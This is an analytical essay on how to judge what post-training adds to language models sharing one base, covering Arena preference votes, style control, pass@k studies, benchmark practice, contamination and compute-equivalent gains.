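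Evidence that human voters make mistakes is weaker. Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data and so has an interest in the question, checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters had preferred an answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. If none of the votes were ties, Surge AI's reviewers agreed with the voters about as often as a coin toss would. The voters may have missed errors, but the reviewers may also have applied different standards, or the sample may have contained many close contests.

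Style can make an answer more useful. Most people who use a chatbot want an answer they can follow, and headings or a list can make a complicated one easier to use. If voters prefer a snapshot because its answers are clearer, post-training has improved the product, even if every benchmark score stays the same. Companies have good reason to measure user preference as an outcome in its own right.

An Arena score reflects the preferences of a particular group of people. Arena's visitors lean towards software developers, and one sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The group also changes over time. Singh and colleagues found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so two model snapshots from different years may have received quite different requests.

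Style control can overcorrect because longer answers are often better. Li and colleagues give the example of worked reasoning, which makes an answer longer and can make it more accurate. In the invented example of the 75-point lead, length accounted for 0.25 of the log-odds. If half of that came from useful reasoning, only 0.125 should be subtracted, and the adjusted lead would be about 53 points instead of 32. Reasoning models that show their work could therefore lose credit for skills they learned in post-training.

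Style control can also remove too little of style's effect. The original version left out emojis and tone, and the extended one still has no term for confident wording, flattery or a claim to have checked the answer. Each style feature also has a single weight for all prompts. A long answer may please someone who wants an essay plan but annoy someone who asks for the time, and the regression averages these effects. Arena's decision to treat search separately shows that the weights differ between uses.

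These problems arise because the adjustment is observational, as nobody assigned the lengths of the answers at random. Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials. For two snapshots of one base, researchers could give both the same prompts and have an editor rewrite each answer to a common length and layout without changing its content. They would then show voters either the original pair or the edited pair at random. The difference between the two preference rates would measure the effect of length and layout directly. The editor would have to keep every step of the reasoning, because cutting a proof to match a shorter answer would bring back the original problem.

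## What kind of gain post-training adds, and how large it is

A tester who removed every effect of style would still have to work out what the remaining gain consists of. According to Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, a higher score may mean that a model's ceiling has risen, that it works more efficiently, or that the measurement has changed. For two snapshots of one base, it helps to separate four kinds of gain:

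| Kind of gain | Observation that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Better answer format | The gain disappears when graders accept a correct answer in any form |
| Practice on the test's kind of task | The gain shrinks when the same questions come in an unfamiliar form |
| More reliable use of an existing ability | The older snapshot also solves the questions if it gets many attempts |
| New ability | The newer snapshot solves fresh questions that the older one fails in hundreds of attempts, whatever the format |

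One revision can combine all four kinds of gain. The mix affects what to expect from the next revision, because a company can fix a formatting problem only once, while new abilities could keep accumulating.

### Separating format from reasoning

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems and graded its answers both strictly, requiring the correct answer inside a prescribed pair of tags, and leniently, ignoring the tags. A short period of reinforcement learning raised strict accuracy from 5.0% to 17.5%, and the share of answers with the tags from 9% to 53%. Lenient accuracy changed much less. Much of the early gain therefore came from the model learning to put answers it could already work out inside the tags.

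The team then produced almost the same improvement without training. They found patterns in the network's internal activity that reinforcement learning had strengthened, many of them linked to line breaks, mathematical notation and the start of a new step. Adding these patterns to the untrained model's activity raised its strict accuracy to 19.2%.

Another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy was also 40.8%, because 98% of the answers now had the tags. A tester using only the strict grader could not have known that the early gains came mostly from formatting.

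### The elicitation view and the case against it

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which Interconnects quotes. The hypothesis is that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches the model which formats to use with people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into a good assistant.

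Interconnects also attributes most of the ability to the base but rejects the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can change a model a great deal and improve its results on conversational tests such as Arena, though those gains do not always extend to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long reasoning and raise its scores on a range of reasoning tests. The essay still counts this as elicitation because the training strengthens useful behaviour already latent in the base.

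Its main evidence is how little data reinforcement learning needs. One supervised dataset, OpenMathInstruct 2, contained up to 14.3 million examples, yet reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can produce much higher scores on MATH. A few thousand problems seem too few to teach a model mathematics from the beginning. But the comparison understates how much data reinforcement learning uses, since the model writes many attempts at each problem and learns from all of them.

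Critics of the elicitation view argue that post-training also teaches specific skills, which would explain why scores kept improving as supervised datasets grew to millions of examples. Interconnects cites *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, by Raghavendra and colleagues, as clear evidence that post-training can teach new skills. It adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume the model has seen it in pretraining.

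That assumption makes the elicitation view hard to refute. Pretraining data cover so much of the web that a defender can always say the base model already had a skill. To test the view, researchers need a measure of a base model's abilities that does not depend on its first answer.

### Many attempts at the same question

One such measure is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

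1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical test with two problems, the base model solves the first in 10% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, the model solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

| Attempts allowed | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 42% | 50% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 50% |

An ordinary benchmark includes only the first row, where the trained model scores more than seven times as high as the base model. In the last row, the base model solves twice as many problems as the trained model.

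Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found milder versions of this pattern in several model families. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checkable answers, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained the base of Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested it on 821 others and on 500 problems from MATH:

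| Model | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| After 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| After 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

On MATH, training added 40 points to the score for one attempt and almost nothing to the score for 256 attempts. The Omni-MATH results are more informative because the base model still had room to improve at 256 attempts. After 150 training steps, the difference from the base's score at 256 attempts was too small to matter, and some of the other algorithms tested scored slightly above the base. By 450 steps, the score had fallen by 5.2 points, a little over twice the standard error of that change if the errors are independent.

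The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models missed. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had missed.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's results. An AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so 1,024 random guesses, the number of attempts behind the AIME curves, would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 it had solved. On AIME, it had one for five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. Programming problems are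 less open to guessing because the code must pass every test.

These results support the elicitation view, but they also imply that elicitation can be very useful. The base model could solve 69% of the Omni-MATH problems in 256 attempts, while the best of six training algorithms reached about 28% on the first attempt. A later recipe could add about 40 points to first-attempt accuracy without solving any problem the base model couldn't solve in those 256 attempts. For someone who gets one answer and cannot check it, that gain would be as useful as a new ability.

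Some of the measured gain also comes from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the base model no solved examples, and its answers were often badly formatted or made no sense. Allowing the model many attempts reduces this handicap, because only one has to succeed.

### Why training can stay inside the base's range

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trace the limit to the way a common algorithm, GRPO, calculates its training signal. For each problem, the model makes a group of attempts, and each attempt receives a reward r of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes

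advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If one attempt in eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and that of each failure is about −0.4, so training strongly reinforces the rare success. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

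Their remedy starts by having the model attempt each problem 256 times, to find the limit of what it can currently solve. They then pick 20 problems near or just beyond that limit, have a stronger model write solutions, and fine-tune the original model on them before applying ordinary reinforcement learning. They run this whole cycle three times. Across five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, it raised the average share of problems solved within 256 attempts by 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered it by 0.5 points.

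This is the strongest reply to Yue and colleagues among these studies, but it does not show that reinforcement learning alone can train a model to solve problems its base cannot, because the new solutions came from a teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation was an exception, since a Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base at every number of attempts. Both results show that post-training can extend what a model solves, so a company that trains a new snapshot on a stronger model's answers may add abilities the shared base lacked.

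Longer training may help too. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning improved a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model by 54.8% on logic puzzles and 14.7% on mathematics. These gains are in ordinary scores, though, and could come from greater reliability.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes some researchers' argument that reinforcement learning combines old abilities into new ones. Such gains are hard to classify. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each right half the time. It will solve the whole problem in about 0.1% of attempts, so even 256 attempts will usually all fail. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 90%, the model will solve the problem 35% of the time. Measured by pass@256, this would probably count as a new ability, although the base model could already do every step.

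The same ambiguity applies to long agent tasks, on which DeepSeek's V4-Flash and the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved greatly. Yue and colleagues tested models with at most 32 billion parameters on problems answered in one turn. They suggest that reinforcement learning might go further when a model interacts with an environment over many turns. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the largest models of 2026, whose training includes far more of that interaction.

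### Gains and losses behind an average

Methods other than reinforcement learning can also narrow a model's range. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) repeatedly fine-tuned models on their own correct answers. One model's score on school mathematics rose from 41.6% to 53.9%. But as first-attempt accuracy rose in these experiments, the models gave less varied answers and did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem.

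An average score can hide such losses. If training turns 20% of the answers from wrong to right and 15% from right to wrong, the score rises by only 5 points, although 35% of the answers have changed. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) instead compared nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, with a correction for lucky guesses.

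In their results, instruction tuning and reasoning training produced the largest gains in mathematics and logic. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and were highest in culture and general knowledge. DeepSeek's revisions showed a similar contrast between reasoning and recall. But a wrong answer after training does not prove the model has lost the fact. One mathematics model seemed to have forgotten material in every category, largely because it did not follow the prompt and sometimes produced random text in several languages.

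### Practice on the test's kind of task

A model can also improve by practising multiple-choice questions or school mathematics problems without seeing the test itself. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured this effect by comparing 56 base models, some trained before November 2023 and some later. At the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

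Every model was then fine-tuned on the same practice material, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The older models improved far more, and their gaps with the newer models on both tests shrank to half a point, which was not statistically significant. The newer models' apparent advantage came mainly from earlier practice of this kind.

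Two further experiments support that explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only some of the older models recreated the gaps, at 8.6 and 22.3 points, and giving all of them the same further training removed the gaps. The second changed the format of two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag. These tests normally check which answer a model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and in that format newer models had no clear advantage. When the team listed the options and asked for a letter, as in MMLU, newer models scored higher. Memorised questions would not explain why the lead depended on the format.

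The main study covers base models, but its results were much the same for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models. When two snapshots share a base, practice is a plausible source of part of any gain, since companies can most easily add it in post-training. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise on SWE-bench Verified could partly reflect practice at fixing issues in Python projects. That would still help people who need such issues fixed, but the improvement might not extend to other programming work.

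A tester would learn more here by changing the form of the test than by giving both snapshots the same extra training. Extra training is less conclusive than it was for base models because these snapshots differ only in their post-training, and enough further post-training might bring them to the same score whatever the original gain consisted of. If a ten-point lead on multiple-choice questions falls to two points when the same questions require a written answer, most of the lead depended on the familiar multiple-choice format.

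### Contamination

Contamination differs from practice because the model has trained on the test questions themselves or close copies of them. If this material was in the base's pretraining data, both snapshots inherited it, and subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the effect. Some may remain if the newer snapshot is better at recalling what it memorised. The comparison is distorted most when the material was only in the newer snapshot's post-training data.

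*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspicious result among models built on Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. One derivative, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next best models on that base scored 36% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause. They note that other developers usually reproduce a broadly useful method, while an isolated jump may come from leaked questions or narrow training for the benchmark.

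The best check is to test both snapshots on new questions of similar difficulty, written after both snapshots were made. If a revision gains ten points on a public test but only three on the new one, the other seven depend on something specific to the public test, whether leaked questions or practice on its style.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for contamination in AIME 2025 scores. They used scores on the older 500-problem MATH test to predict 90 models' AIME scores. Models released after the competition did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). This makes a large, widespread effect less likely. It does not rule out contamination in a single model, such as DeepSeek's R1-0528, because one contaminated snapshot would barely change the average.

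### Turning points into compute

Five points on MMLU and five on AIME are hard to compare. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert both into a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C, without the improvement.
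2. Measure the score of the same model with the improvement.
3. Estimate the compute, C′, that a model without the improvement would need to match the second score.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that using ten times as much pretraining compute adds 12 points on some test. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, multiplying compute by 10^(g/12) adds g points. A revision that adds 6 points therefore raises the score as much as using 10^0.5, or about 3.2, times the pretraining compute.

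The compute equivalent of a gain depends heavily on the test. The same 6-point gain would equal a 100-fold increase in compute if tenfold compute added only 3 points, but a 1.8-fold increase if it added 24. Near the top of a test, where more compute hardly raises the score, even a small gain can convert into a very large factor. The conversion can't be made on tests where scores show no tendency to rise with compute. In data on leading commercial models, Zhang and colleagues found no such tendency for the hardest MATH problems, although GPQA Diamond scores did rise with pretraining compute.

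Davidson and colleagues' figures for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model made from GPT-3 by supervised fine-tuning and preference training, also show that no single multiplier describes what post-training did for the model. For following instructions, the gain was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 3,900 times. On some other language tests it was equivalent to an increase of more than 130 times, and on many more there was no gain. The extra training used about 0.3% as much compute as the original training.

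Most of the improvements surveyed in "AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining" helped as much as using more than five times the training compute, and some as much as using more than 20 times. But the paper's "post-training enhancements" also include prompts, tools and scaffolds, which are test conditions when comparing models built on the same base. On one benchmark, putting a few solved examples in the prompt helped as much as using more than 26 times the training compute, with no further training. Better prompts might also have narrowed the gap METR measured between GPT-4 and its raw base model.

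Many of the estimates are lower bounds. Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use tools, beat GPT-3 on several tests. GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute, so the gain on those tests was worth at least a 20-fold increase in compute. Davidson and colleagues took such results from other papers and have little confidence in any single figure. They also warn that extra pretraining tends to improve a model more broadly than an enhancement does. A gain worth five times the compute on one test therefore does not make a model as good overall as one trained with five times the compute.

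Post-training takes more compute than it did in 2023. In that survey, the added training usually took less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. The extra reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1 Think alone used about 11% as many GPU-days as training its base model. A fair estimate of a revision's value has to count the compute used to make it against its gains.

### The best attainable score at fixed compute

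Compute-equivalent gains measure one improvement at a time. Zhang and colleagues studied the best performance that post-training can get from a base model of a given size. They used about 5,000 existing results and more than 2,000 new ones for models from 2022 to 2026. Many of these models share a base, and the new results include 143 models built on Mistral-7B-v0.3.

For each of six tests, the team plotted the scores of post-trained models against the pretraining compute of their bases and fitted an S-shaped curve that about 98% of the models should fall below. They used this curve instead of the single best score because the best score rises as more people try, and it can come from a contaminated model.

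The table shows the estimated limit for a base trained with 10²⁴ operations, roughly enough to train a 10-billion-parameter model on 17 trillion tokens. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MuSR tests multi-step reasoning.

| Test | Limit at 10²⁴ operations | Change in the limit over time | Gain over raw bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 82.8% | Some early rise | Large |
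| MATH, hardest problems | 53.9% | Rising | Large |
| BBH | 70.0% | Stable | Much smaller |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Stable | Much smaller |
| MuSR | 53.5% | Stable | Much smaller |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable | Much smaller |

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the limit had moved over four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the curve to models from one period and compared it with models from the next. If the limit had not moved, 98% of the later models should also have been below the curve. On the four stable tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%. In mathematics, too many later models were above the curve, so the limit had risen.

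The raw bases were already close to the limit on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. The MMLU-Pro result agrees with GPT-4's exam results, where post-training barely changed the average. Bases trained with more compute sometimes had lower raw scores than smaller ones, but the best post-trained scores rose with compute much more consistently. On MuSR, larger bases were not clearly better until after post-training. The larger bases evidently had potential that their raw scores did not show, as the elicitation view would predict.

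The scoring method may explain part of the contrast between tests. The leaderboard behind this data scores BBH, MMLU-Pro, MuSR and GPQA by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. The model can't reason at length before answering, so these scores can show little of the main benefit of newer post-training. On IFEval and MATH, the model writes out a full answer. DeepSeek's V3-0324 improved on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA without a new base, in tests that probably let it write out its reasoning. Post-training may therefore add more under other conditions than the stable limits in this data suggest.

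Base size still mattered for knowledge. At the end of the period the data cover, the estimated upper limit on a 13-billion-parameter model's score was about 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. Post-training cannot explain all of the mathematics score, because developers had also begun training small base models on more and better data, which improved them without adding parameters.

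### New post-training on old bases

The most direct evidence comes from models released after the public leaderboard closed in March 2025. Zhang and colleagues tested models released up to March 2026 and separated those built on base families already on the leaderboard from those built on new ones. For the old families, the bases stayed the same while developers had another year to improve their post-training methods.

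The limits estimated from the earlier leaderboard still held on almost every test. The exception was mathematics, where scores rose mainly among models with high pretraining compute. The most notable outliers appear to have been models with new bases, which suggests that better pretraining or mid-training contributed to the rise. Another year of post-training on old bases did not clearly raise the best scores on these tests above what earlier recipes had reached.

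A company can still improve its own model a great deal within such a limit. The curve describes the top 2% of attempts by many developers, and a typical first release may be well below it. A second recipe that moves a snapshot from the middle of the range towards the top would produce a large gain over the first recipe on the same base, even if the limit did not change.

Also, none of the six tests requires a model to act over many steps, which is the kind of task where the largest recent gains have occurred. Most of the models are small open ones whose developers had modest budgets. Zhang and colleagues accept that a new kind of recipe could raise the limit at fixed compute, in which case more new models than expected would score above the old curve. Nobody has yet fitted such a curve to agent tests like DeepSWE, on which V4-Flash improved most.
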